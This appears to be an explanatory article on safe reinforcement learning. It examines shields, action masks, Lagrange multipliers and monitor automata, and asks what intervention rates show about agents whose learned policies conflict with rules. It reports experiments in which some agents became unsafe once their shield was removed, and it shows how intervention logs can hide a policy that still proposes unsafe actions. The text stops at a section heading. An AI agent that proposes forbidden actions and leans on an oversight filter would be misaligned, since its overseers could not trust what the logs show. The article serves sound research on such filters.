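# Shield Interventions, Lagrange Multipliers and Automaton Logs as Evidence of Conflict Between Rules and Learned Policies

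## What are the three signals, and what does it mean for a rule and a policy to disagree?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that makes one decision after another, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually have other requirements too. A drone should deliver its parcel without hitting a building, and a controller should keep a water tank warm cheaply without letting it overflow. Designers can state such a requirement separately, as a rule, and build it into the agent's training or operation, but the learned behaviour may still differ from what the rule requires. Several common ways of imposing a rule produce a quantity that looks like a measurement of this difference: how often a filter overrides the agent's choices, how much weight training gives to a penalty for breaking the rule, or which states an automaton passes through while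 it tracks compliance.

### The agent, its reward and its rules

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At every step the agent sees the state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to the next state.

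The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which is the sum of all rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away counting for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

Nothing in this model marks an action as forbidden, so a designer who wants a rule to affect the agent has to change the reward, the available actions, or the definition of the state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists three routes: shaping the reward so that unsafe actions earn little reward, adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. Automata can work alongside any of these because they add a memory of past events to the state.

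For example, a hospital delivery robot chooses on each trip between a short route through a ward, which earns a reward of 10, and a detour, which earns 7. One rule forbids it from entering the ward. If it enters anyway, a second rule requires it to report the entry before its next delivery.

Logicians who study obligation call the reporting rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when the agent violates a primary one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to ensure that an order goes out next. The basic model handles such duties awkwardly because whether the robot may make a delivery now depends on what it did earlier, not only on where it is in the building.

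### Shields and action masks

A shield checks actions against a rule and blocks or replaces those that break it. Earlier work had attached shields to other automatic controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents and described two places to put them. A post-posed shield sits after the agent. The policy chooses an action (the proposed action), and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a safe one, so the action that reaches the environment (the executed action) may differ from the proposed one. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions, from which the policy must choose.

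Both versions solve a game in advance to work out which actions are safe. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "until", and translates it into an automaton that must stay in safe states. The designer also supplies a coarse model of how the environment can respond to actions. An algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any response the model allows, then computes the set of positions from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside this set, whatever the environment does next.

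Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and always flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm uses these facts to derive a shield that stops the agent from opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

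So a shield can override an agent well before any breach. An agent that proposes to open the valve at 95 litres has not yet broken the rule, and on most occasions the tank might not have overflowed. The shield blocks the proposal because opening the valve could cause an overflow.

The same authors tested shields in simulation on grid worlds, a car circling a block, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents followed the rules while learning and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. In the grid worlds, the shield had an exact model of the environment, which few physical settings would offer.

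Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) later drew a finer distinction between types of filter in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Replacement swaps an unsafe proposed action for some safe action, projection moves it to the nearest safe action, and masking is another name for preemptive shielding. For replacement and projection, they define an intervention rate as the share of steps in an episode at which the filter altered the action.

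A mask leaves no altered actions to count. When the agent has a finite menu of actions, the mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{permitted}}\pi(b|s)}\quad\text{for permitted } a.$$

The nearest equivalent to an override is the masked probability, $1-\sum_{b\ \text{permitted}}\pi(b|s)$, which is the probability that this rescaling discards. In practice, the mask gives forbidden actions a large negative score, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes. The masked probability goes unrecorded unless an engineer adds code to compute it from the policy's raw scores before the mask changes them.

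### A cost, a limit and a multiplier

Constrained training leaves the set of available actions unchanged. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the Markov decision process, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most $d$. For the robot, the cost could be 1 whenever it enters the ward and 0 otherwise, and $d$ would be the (discounted) number of entries the hospital will tolerate.

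The limit applies to an expectation, so a policy that takes the ward route on one trip in twenty can satisfy the constraint if $d$ is large enough, even though each of those entries breaks the rule as a nurse would understand it. The constraint prohibits entry outright only when $d=0$. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such cumulative limits with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step and which designers often leave to an external safety filter.

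The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to train the agent on $r-\lambda c$, the reward minus a weighted cost. The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. Each constraint has its own multiplier. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) recommend this method over setting penalty weights by hand, because it is hard to predict what behaviour a hand-picked weight will produce.

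The multiplier is a by-product of the search for a good policy, but Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the "price" of violating the constraint. They take a high value at the optimum to mean that the agent gives up a lot of reward to lower the cost.

### An automaton that follows events

An automaton, or finite-state machine, is a finite set of states with instructions for moving between them when certain events occur. In reinforcement learning, it relies on a labelling function to turn raw data into events. The function might map a robot's coordinates to "entered the ward" or "made a delivery".

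*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated office on a 12 by 9 grid, where the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office to earn a reward of 1. Being in the office without the coffee earns no reward, so position alone cannot determine the reward. An automaton therefore remembers whether the agent has the coffee, with one state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee", and two more for success and failure. A successful run of four moves produces the log *no coffee, no coffee, has coffee, has coffee, has coffee, success*, which starts with the automaton's initial state and adds one entry per label. This automaton is a reward machine because it also assigns the reward on its transitions.

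A monitor automaton only observes the run. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines it as a machine that reads the events so far and outputs *true* if they already guarantee that the property holds, *false* if they already rule it out, and *inconclusive* otherwise. These verdicts are rather coarse for the robot's reporting duty. The verdict is inconclusive before any ward entry, since the robot might enter later and fail to report, and it stays inconclusive after an entry while the report is outstanding. It becomes false only on a delivery without a report. The automaton's internal state distinguishes the two inconclusive cases, because the machine has to track whether a report is outstanding. A log of states therefore holds more information than a log of verdicts, and the useful distinction for this kind of duty is between satisfied, pending and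 broken.

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumes perfect event detectors and acknowledges that this is unrealistic in many real problems. Parać and colleagues drop the assumption and have the agent keep a probability for each event. *Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that a monitor's verdict reflects only what the observations so far establish, which may be less than what has happened. For example, if the robot's door sensor fails, the log will show no entry even if the robot went through the door.

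### Three kinds of disagreement

"The policy conflicts with the rule" can mean three things. In proposal conflict, the policy proposes actions the rule forbids. In reward conflict, the best return available under the rule is lower than the best return available without it. In behavioural conflict, the robot actually breaks the rule.

The three kinds can each occur alone, but they often occur together. If the robot trains on its rewards of 10 and 7 with no filter and no constraint, it will learn to propose the ward, it will go there, and a rule that stopped it would reduce its reward by 3 units per trip.

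For proposal conflict alone, change the example so that both routes pay 7, and put a post-posed shield behind the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle learning when the shield replaces an action. The agent can assign a punishment to the action it proposed, or it can credit that action with whatever reward the replacement earned. Take the second way. A proposal to enter the ward now ends in the detour and earns 7, exactly as a proposal to take the detour does. Learning has no reason to favour either, and the policy may go on proposing the ward indefinitely. The robot never goes there and the rule costs nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this outcome, noting that unsafe choices can then be part of an optimal policy and that the shield has to stay on after training. (How such policies fare when somebody removes the shield is an experimental question.)

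Price conflict occurs alone when a robot reliably proposes and takes a detour that earns a reward of 7 instead of 10. The robot gives up 3 units on every trip, but neither its proposals nor its movements show this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar simulation, in which a drone had to deliver a package past buildings while wind had a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. Preemptive shields permitted an action only if the risk of a crash within 20 steps, assuming the safest possible flying afterwards, was at most a set threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Under the thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings. Under the threshold of 0, it took the long way round and ended with a lower reward, although it had no opportunity to propose anything forbidden.

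The lenient shields are the right baseline in that simulation. The drone trained without a shield also collected less reward than drones with lenient shields, even though it faced no restriction. Price conflict concerns the best attainable returns with and without the rule, and the return of an unshielded agent that has learned badly is a poor estimate of the best return without the rule.

Behavioural conflict can arise by accident. When the drone tries to fly north from one particular cell, there is some probability that the wind will blow it into a building. A shield with a threshold above zero may permit this move, so the drone can crash after an action that was within the rules. A wrong model has the same effect, because the shield gives no protection in a dangerous state that the model lists as harmless. For the robot, suppose that both routes again give a reward of 7 and the policy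 always proposes the detour, but an outdated floor plan takes the detour through the ward. The robot then breaks the rule with nothing to gain and without a single forbidden proposal. As far as the policy is concerned, this seems to be a malfunction rather than a disagreement, but the robot is still in the ward, and a log of its movements would look the same whether the cause was the floor plan or the policy.

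The kinds of conflict also depend on different things, which affects what could count as evidence for each. Price conflict depends on the rewards, the environment and the rule, so it exists before any training and stays the same however the policy changes. Conflict in a policy's proposals can change from one update to the next. Behavioural conflict depends on what happened in a particular run, including the weather and the state of the sensors.

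Each signal seems to match one kind of conflict. The intervention rate counts forbidden proposals, so it seems to measure proposal conflict. When a mask is used, the masked probability takes its place. The multiplier seems to measure price conflict directly. The automaton's states record what the robot did and in what order, so they seem to capture behavioural conflict. They also record whether the robot made its report afterwards. The next sections test these pairings, starting with the intervention rate.

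## What does a shield's intervention rate measure?

An intervention is a step at which the shield makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. Different ways of counting interventions can give very different numbers for the same run.

### Steps, episodes and sizes

The per-step rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps. The per-episode rate is the share of episodes that contain at least one intervention. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of an intervention and an episode lasts 200 steps. The probability that an episode has no interventions is then $0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$, so about 87% of episodes contain at least one. Both 1% per step and 87% per episode would accurately describe the same shield's intervention rate.

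Real interventions are rarely independent, since an agent that is close to an obstacle now will probably still be close to it at the next step. Converting between per-step and per-episode rates therefore requires knowing how the interventions cluster. For example, a per-step rate of 1% over 200-step episodes averages two interventions per episode. If every episode has exactly two, the per-episode rate is 100%. If they come in bursts of 20, with at most one burst per episode, the per-episode rate is 10%. If the shield overrides every step of one episode in a hundred and none in the others, the per-episode rate is 1%.

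Neither rate measures how much the shield changed the actions. A filter that trims the steering by a tenth of a degree at every step has a per-step rate of 100%, while one that swings the wheel from full left to full right once in a thousand steps has a per-step rate of 0.1%. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the log also gives the size of each correction, usually as the distance $\lVert a_{\text{executed}}-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert$. Actions chosen from a fixed list, such as "ward" or "detour", usually have no natural distance between them, so the log gives only the number of interventions.

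For an action mask, let $m(s)$ be the masked probability in state $s$. A post-posed shield with the same list of forbidden actions would intervene on the same policy in state $s$ with probability exactly $m(s)$, so the average of $m(s)$ over all steps is the mask's equivalent of the per-step intervention rate.

The per-episode version takes a little more work, because the mask makes every permitted action more likely by a factor of $1/(1-m(s))$. Undoing this factor at every step gives the probability that the policy, running without the mask, would propose at least one forbidden action in an episode:

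$$1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{masked runs}}\Big[\prod_t \big(1-m(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A constant masked probability of 1% gives 87% over 200 steps, as before.

### What the per-episode rate can bound

A per-episode rate can put a ceiling on the danger of running the policy without its shield. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved this for SAILR, a training method in which a filter hands control to a backup policy whenever a proposed action is too much riskier than what the backup would do. For an episode of any length,

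$$P(\text{breach}\mid\text{no shield})\;\le\;P(\text{breach}\mid\text{shield})+P(\text{forbidden proposal}\mid\text{no shield}).$$

Each term is the probability that the event happens at least once in the episode. A forbidden proposal is one the shield would block.

This holds because the two terms on the right cover every unshielded episode that ends in a breach. In some of these episodes, the policy never proposes a forbidden action. The shield would not have changed any step of such an episode, so the episode is at least as likely with the shield as without it, and the first term covers it. In the rest, the policy proposes a forbidden action at some point, and the second term covers them. The argument only requires that the shield never makes a permitted action less likely, so it also works for masks.

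The last term describes a run without the shield, but it can be estimated from shielded runs. If a shield passes permitted actions unchanged, shielded and unshielded runs have the same chances of visiting the same states and making the same proposals until the first intervention. A first forbidden proposal is therefore equally likely in both, and the share of shielded episodes with an intervention is an estimate of the last term. SAILR relies on the same fact when it cuts each shielded run at the first intervention and uses everything before the cut as training data from the unshielded policy. Later interventions in the same episode don't count towards the bound, because by then the shield has moved the agent into states that the policy might never have reached alone.

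Suppose engineers test a finished policy behind its shield, and the policy breaks the rule in 0.1% of episodes while the shield intervenes in 4%. Without the shield, the policy would break the rule in at most 4.1% of episodes. The log can narrow this range slightly. A breach before any intervention would have happened without the shield too, so if all the observed breaches are of this type, the probability of a breach without the shield is between 0.1% and 4.1%. If they all came after an intervention, it is between 0 and 4%.

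Intervention rates are estimates from a finite number of episodes. A rate of 4% measured on 1,000 independent episodes has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. A log of 100 episodes with no interventions is still compatible with a per-episode rate of nearly 3%.

A per-step rate can't go into the bound directly. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained for simulated balancing and hovering tasks behind a run-time assurance filter. It reports that the filter acted on 0.2% of steps for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. An episode contained roughly 170 decisions, so if interventions were independent, they would have occurred in about 29% of episodes. That share would be lower, possibly by a lot, if interventions clustered in the same episodes.

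The bound is useful only if, among other conditions, the shield is sound, meaning that it keeps breaches rare. The inequality also holds for a bad shield, but the first term is then large, or unknown if nobody detects the breaches. A theorem can sometimes supply this term. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) construct a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit, both during and after training. Their method requires a finite environment and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which are hard requirements to meet for a physical robot.

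The environment also has to stay the same. Haroon and colleagues tested a trained controller for a cart that balances a pole. The filter had acted on 0.0% of steps, but when they ran the same policy on a simulated cart-pole with 0.7 times the original mass, the per-step rate rose to 13.91%. The filter's predictions still assumed the old mass, so they were somewhat wrong as well. An intervention rate describes a policy in a particular environment, and a log from the original cart-pole would not have shown that the rate would rise on the lighter one.

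Finally, the log has to come from the policy whose safety is in question. A training log pools the proposals of thousands of successive policies, most of them worse than the final one. The log also comes from a different policy if the agent sometimes acts at random while engineers collect it but always takes its preferred action afterwards.

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound is only an upper limit, because it is calculated as if every episode with a forbidden proposal would have ended in a breach. If an agent tries to open the water tank's valve at 95 litres in every episode, its per-episode rate is 100% and the bound is uninformative, even if the tank would hardly ever have overflowed. A low per-episode rate is therefore good evidence that removing the shield would be fairly safe, but a high rate doesn't prove that harm would follow. Researchers would have to run the policy without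 the shield to find out, preferably in simulation, which is also how they test for shield dependence.

### Strict thresholds and short look-ahead

A high rate may have more to do with the shield's settings than with the policy. One such setting is how much risk the shield tolerates. In Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the shield is a mask for environments that involve chance. For each action $a$ it computes a risk $v(a)$, the lowest achievable probability of a later breach once the agent has taken that action. It then keeps the action only if

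$$\delta\, v(a)\le \min_b v(b),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\delta=1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose any of three actions, with risks of 1%, 2% and 10%. At $\delta=1$ the shield removes the two riskier actions, so the masked probability is 2/3. At $\delta=0.5$ the 2% action just passes, and the masked probability falls to 1/3. At $\delta=0.05$ all three actions pass, and it falls to zero. The masked probability changes even though the policy stays the same. The rule is also abrupt. If the safest action has no risk, any $\delta$ above zero removes every action that has some, whether the risk is one in a million or one in two.

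Jansen and colleagues also allow $\delta$ to change during a run. The shield loosens when the agent stops making progress on its task and tightens again once progress resumes. A drop in the masked probability could therefore come from a change in the shield rather than in the agent, so a log of masked probabilities is hard to interpret unless it also records $\delta$.

Designers often add a safety margin, with a similar effect. Wagener and colleagues trained a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, under a rule that required one part of its body to stay at a height between 0.4 and 1. One of their filters intervened whenever it predicted a height above 0.9. An action that would raise that part to 0.95 would comply with the rule but still trigger an intervention.

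The intervention rate also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. A shield that looks only one step ahead can permit a choice after which every available action leads to a breach. It will then intervene whatever the policy proposes, so interventions at that point contain no information about what the policy prefers.

Wagener and colleagues construct a small example of this. An agent can step into a dead end, which gives a reward of 1, or to a harmless position, which gives 0. The only move out of the dead end breaks the rule. A shield with one step of look-ahead permits the step into the dead end and intervenes on the next move. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each intervention and $\gamma=0.9$, the dead end is worth $1-0.9=0.1$. This is more than the harmless position is worth, so the best policy enters the dead end every time and has a per-episode rate of 100%. A shield with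 two steps of look-ahead would block the step into the dead end. The agent would receive the penalty immediately, without first collecting the reward, so the best policy would never trigger the shield. The per-episode rate drops from 100% to 0%, although the reward, penalty, rule and environment stay the same.

Wagener and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment suggests that such dead ends also occur in less artificial settings. The filter with the 0.9 margin looked one step ahead, and another looked 16 steps ahead. The agent trained with the one-step filter committed no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed, while the agents trained with the 16-step filter remained consistently safe. They think dead ends are the likely reason. The experiment compared safety after removal, not the number of interventions, so we can't infer from it how much the look-ahead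 changed that number.

More look-ahead doesn't always mean fewer dead ends or more interventions. Jansen and colleagues limited their shield's look-ahead to 10 steps, partly because the probability of a breach over an unlimited future is often 1 whatever the agent does. Their rule compares each action with the safest one, so if every action has a risk of 1, it blocks none of them. In their tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, 10 steps were too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The shielded agent won 84% of its training games on a small board with one ghost, but on larger boards it won only 7% with three ghosts and none with four. If a surrounded player faces nearly the same risk in every direction, the shield has little to block even over a short horizon, and the masked probability is low even though the player is in danger.

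A shield with an absolute limit, such as one that blocks any action whose risk exceeds 5%, would instead block every move of a surrounded player, and the masked probability would be 1. Jansen and colleagues considered an absolute limit and noted that it could leave the agent with no permitted action. The same policy in the same hopeless position can therefore have a masked probability of 0 or 1, depending on how the designer defined the limit.

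A low intervention rate from Jansen and colleagues' shield also needs cautious interpretation, because the shield judges each action on the assumption that the agent will make the safest possible choices afterwards. They acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a breach with high probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that the shield has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice. In the bound above, the first term could therefore be large even when the second is small.

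### Exploration noise

Training also produces interventions unrelated to what the agent has learned. Many learning algorithms make the agent occasionally take a random action to discover alternatives. The Pac-Man agent did this on 5% of its moves. Suppose that a similar agent has a post-posed shield, that one of its four moves is forbidden at every step, and that its preferred move is always permitted. A random move is forbidden a quarter of the time, so the per-step intervention rate is $0.05\times 0.25=1.25\%$. Random moves alone would therefore cause at least one intervention in about 92% of 200-step episodes.

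More training wouldn't remove these interventions. The per-step rate would fall as the agent learned and then level off at 1.25%, which an observer could mistake for lasting conflict. Measuring the rate with exploration switched off would avoid this mistake. Haroon and colleagues did this with their pendulum agents, which took 5% of their actions at random by the end of training but none in the evaluation episodes.

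This remedy works less well for policies that are random by design. Many algorithms learn a probability for each action and sample from those probabilities, during training and sometimes in deployment. If such a policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 1%, a single measurement can't show whether that probability is still falling toward zero or has settled at 1%. Measurements at several points in training would help.

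### The system around the filter

The largest effect in these experiments came from a design decision about timing. In most control systems the agent acts at fixed intervals. Haroon and colleagues instead let their pendulum agent choose both a torque and how long to hold it, between 0.05 and 0.40 seconds. Before each hold of length $\tau$, the filter predicts the angle from upright at the end of it,

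$$\hat\theta=\theta+\tau\dot\theta+\tfrac12\tau^2\ddot\theta,$$

where $\dot\theta$ is the current speed of rotation and $\ddot\theta$ the acceleration under the proposed torque, according to a simplified linear model. If the predicted angle exceeds 0.15 radians (8.6°), the filter substitutes a torque from a conventional backup controller and cuts the hold to 0.05 seconds.

When the agent could choose its timing freely, it held its torques for 0.396 seconds on average, and the filter acted on 0.0% of steps. The researchers then trained an agent that could choose only the torque, with the hold fixed at 0.40 seconds. The filter acted on 80.6% of this second agent's steps, even though its hold time was almost the same as the first agent's average.

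The filter's formula explains much of the difference. When a pendulum leans by 0.05 radians (about 3°) and is falling at 0.3 radians per second, any torque the motor can produce, from −2 to 2 newton-metres, passes the filter if the hold is 0.05 seconds. If the hold is 0.40 seconds, only torques between about −1.6 and −0.3 pass, because anything weaker lets the pendulum fall too far and anything stronger throws it over to the other side. An agent that can choose its timing can use short holds in such moments and save long ones for when the pendulum is nearly upright and still, while an agent with a fixed long hold has to find a torque in the narrow band every time.

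This is proposal conflict by definition, because the policy kept proposing actions that the filter blocked. But it seems more likely that the agent couldn't comply, or at least didn't learn how during training, than that it had learned to prefer unsafe actions. Training subtracted 100 from its reward for every override, far more than it could gain in a single step, so it had a strong incentive to comply. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the filter intervened so often that the system effectively ran on the backup controller, whatever the agent learned.

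The intervention rate also depends on whether one counts steps or running time. Overridden steps lasted 0.05 seconds and the others 0.40, so the 80.6% of steps that were overridden took up only about 34% of the running time. For a system with variable step lengths, it would make sense to report both.

The result comes from one training run and 100 evaluation episodes, and intervention rates can vary widely between training runs. Three pendulum agents with full control over timing but a different reward setting had an average per-step rate of 15.65% at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 25.32 points. One run near 45% and two near 1% would produce such numbers. Fixing the interval also had different effects on different tasks. The per-step rate stayed at 0.0% for the cart-pole and rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for the quadrotor. The 80.6% is therefore better evidence that system design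 can largely determine the count than that it usually does.

Other design choices can lower the count. Robots that work near people often have a failsafe controller that stops them when a collision is possible, but sudden braking can be unpleasant for the people and strain the hardware. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to make these stops rarer. Each of the agent's actions lasts several control steps, and at every control step their shield checks whether the robot could take one more step and still stop safely. They had found in earlier work that a shield restricts the agent less when it checks more often than the agent acts, so the frequency of checks alone can change the intervention rate.

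Their main proposal is a second check between the policy and the shield. It tests whether the robot could carry out the whole action and then stop, allowing for everything that nearby people and objects might do in the meantime. If the action fails, the system tries random replacements, and if none passes, it uses a neutral action such as zero movement. An alternative version moves the robot's target to a safe point nearby. The new check is stricter than the shield. In a case Thumm and colleagues illustrate, the shield would let the robot begin the proposed action, but the new check replaces it because the robot might meet an obstacle later.

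Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 proposed actions would trigger the failsafe. The new check catches 48 of them and also replaces 20 that would have caused no stop. Failsafe stops fall from 50 to 2, while altered proposals rise from 50 to 70. Someone who read only the failsafe log would conclude that the policy had become much safer, although it had proposed the same actions throughout.

Thumm and colleagues wanted few failsafe interventions so that motion would be smoother, and they report few interventions and no safety violations with their method. But the policy and the additional check together produced the low count, so it doesn't establish that the policy itself changed. It may have, because an agent that trains with such a check gets different experience from one that doesn't.

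Penalizing the agent for using the shield lowers the count in a different way. In a simulated task with a small mobile robot, Thumm and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each failsafe intervention. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to prioritize avoiding the shield over completing the task, and its task performance dropped sharply. Here the policy's actions went directly to the shield, so the lower count did reflect a change in what the policy proposed.

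A shield's log can look the same whether the policy has improved or an additional check is correcting its proposals before they reach the shield. To distinguish the two, engineers can record what the policy proposes before any component alters it, and count how many of those proposals would have triggered the shield. They can also freeze the policy and switch off the additional check, leaving the shield on to protect the robot. If the number of shield interventions jumps back up, the additional check was responsible for the improvement.

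## Does a policy trained under a shield still obey the rule when the shield is removed?

An intervention log is indirect evidence of what a policy would do without the shield. The direct test is to freeze the policy, switch the shield off and run it. A policy has shield dependence if it trained with a shield and performs well or safely only while the shield is on. The half-cheetahs that Wagener and colleagues trained with the one-step filter were an early example.

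Removing a shield can affect how well the agent does its task, how well it obeys the rule, or both. For example, a spacecraft that speeds towards a docking port and brakes just in time completes its task but breaks the speed limit. An experiment that removes the shield and measures only task performance can therefore miss violations of the rule.

### Spacecraft that dock with and without a filter

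Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 settings. Each of the ten had a different random seed, which determines an agent's starting weights and its random choices during training. The researchers ran every finished policy 100 times with its filter on and 100 times with it off.

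One task was to balance a pendulum. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from a second spacecraft and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The main rule for the spacecraft was a speed limit that fell as it got closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

The researchers compared four filters, an explicit and an implicit version of each of two types. A simplex filter switches to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave a set of safe states. An active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies its safety constraints. In the explicit versions, the designer defines the safe states beforehand, while the implicit versions simulate the backup controller to check whether it could keep the agent safe. Each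 agent learned with a standard algorithm, either PPO, which learns from the current policy's own actions, or SAC, which also reuses experience from earlier policies.

In the two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents trained behind an implicit simplex filter docked in 92% of episodes with the filter on and 34% with it off. A second group also received a penalty of 0.001 at every step on which the filter intervened, and its success rate fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was turned off. In three dimensions, agents trained with this penalty docked in 89% of episodes with the filter on and 92% with it off, so they showed no dependence on it. Pendulum agents trained in the same two ways balanced equally well with and without the filter.

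Hamilton and colleagues ask whether agents become dependent on the shield and answer "Sometimes". They attribute the outcome to the random seed. They write that not every agent in the affected groups became dependent, and that other seeds would probably have produced a different set of dependent agents. Their evidence is the larger spread of results in those groups, but the spread of the success rates can't support this. Any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.34\times 0.66}\approx 0.47$, the value they report, whether all ten agents docked a third of the time or a few always docked and the rest never did. The spread of the returns is more informative, but it also pools the episodes of all ten agents.

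Training behind the filter may also matter less than the drop from 92% to 34% suggests. A control group trained with no filter and no penalty, and its success rate fell from 73% with the filter on to 27% with it off. These agents can't have learned to depend on a filter they never trained with, yet they lost 47 percentage points, compared with 58 for the agents that trained behind it. Another group trained without a filter but lost reward for speeding, and it docked in 91% of episodes with the filter on and 93% with it off. The two groups with the largest drops never lost reward for speeding or for triggering the filter, which seems to explain much of their failure.

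Penalizing interventions didn't solve the problem in two dimensions, but the penalty was only 0.001 per step, while the unfiltered group's penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether intervention penalties work worse than speeding penalties or whether this one was too small. Hamilton and colleagues leave the size of the penalty to future work.

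They also found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. However, SAC agents docked in at most 11% of episodes in any setting, so their success rate could not fall much. Their returns could fall further. For SAC agents trained in two dimensions behind the implicit simplex filter, without a penalty, the average return was 0.5 with the filter on and −49 with it off.

Docking success is a poor measure of obedience. In three dimensions, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the filter off (44% of episodes) as with it on (50%), but without the filter they exceeded the speed limit for 152 steps of an average 215-step episode.

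One group of pendulum agents became dependent on the filter. Whenever the filter replaced an agent's action, the researchers recorded the replacement in the training data as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 steps on average with it off.

### Four Snake players that look alike behind a shield

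In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. Whenever the agent's snake approaches a crossing, the shield rates the risk of each corridor in the same way as Jansen and colleagues' shield. It blocks corridors whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold, but always leaves the safest one open.

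One of the researchers' agents received a reward of 100 for a win by any method and only 10 for an apple, which encouraged it to take risks by getting close to the other snake and cutting it off. The researchers trained this agent in four ways, then had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield, which blocks corridors with a risk above 1%.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
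|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield (1%) | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty of 100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield (50%), with the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed about equally well, winning between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games. That range could easily be chance, since the number of wins for a player with a 91% win rate varies by about 9 from one set of 1,000 games to the next. With the shield off, the policy trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained with the strict shield and no penalties. The shield prevented every loss by collision, so anything a policy had failed to learn about collisions didn't affect its shielded score.

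Training rewards would have been just as misleading. All three shielded agents earned more than the unshielded agent during training, because the unshielded agent kept crashing. A team that chose a policy by its training rewards and then removed the shield would have passed over the policy that worked best without it.

The penalties helped, but the penalized policies still won about 100 fewer unshielded games than the policy trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalizes actions that could lead to a collision some steps later, whereas an unshielded agent loses reward for actions that cause one immediately. Immediate feedback may be easier to learn from. They saw a similar pattern with a more cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, although adding penalties to the strict shield considerably reduced that agent's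 collisions. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in operation.

Each row's results appear to come from one trained agent. Hamilton and colleagues think results depend heavily on the random seed, so the exact order of the three shielded policies may not mean much.

### Removing the shield during training

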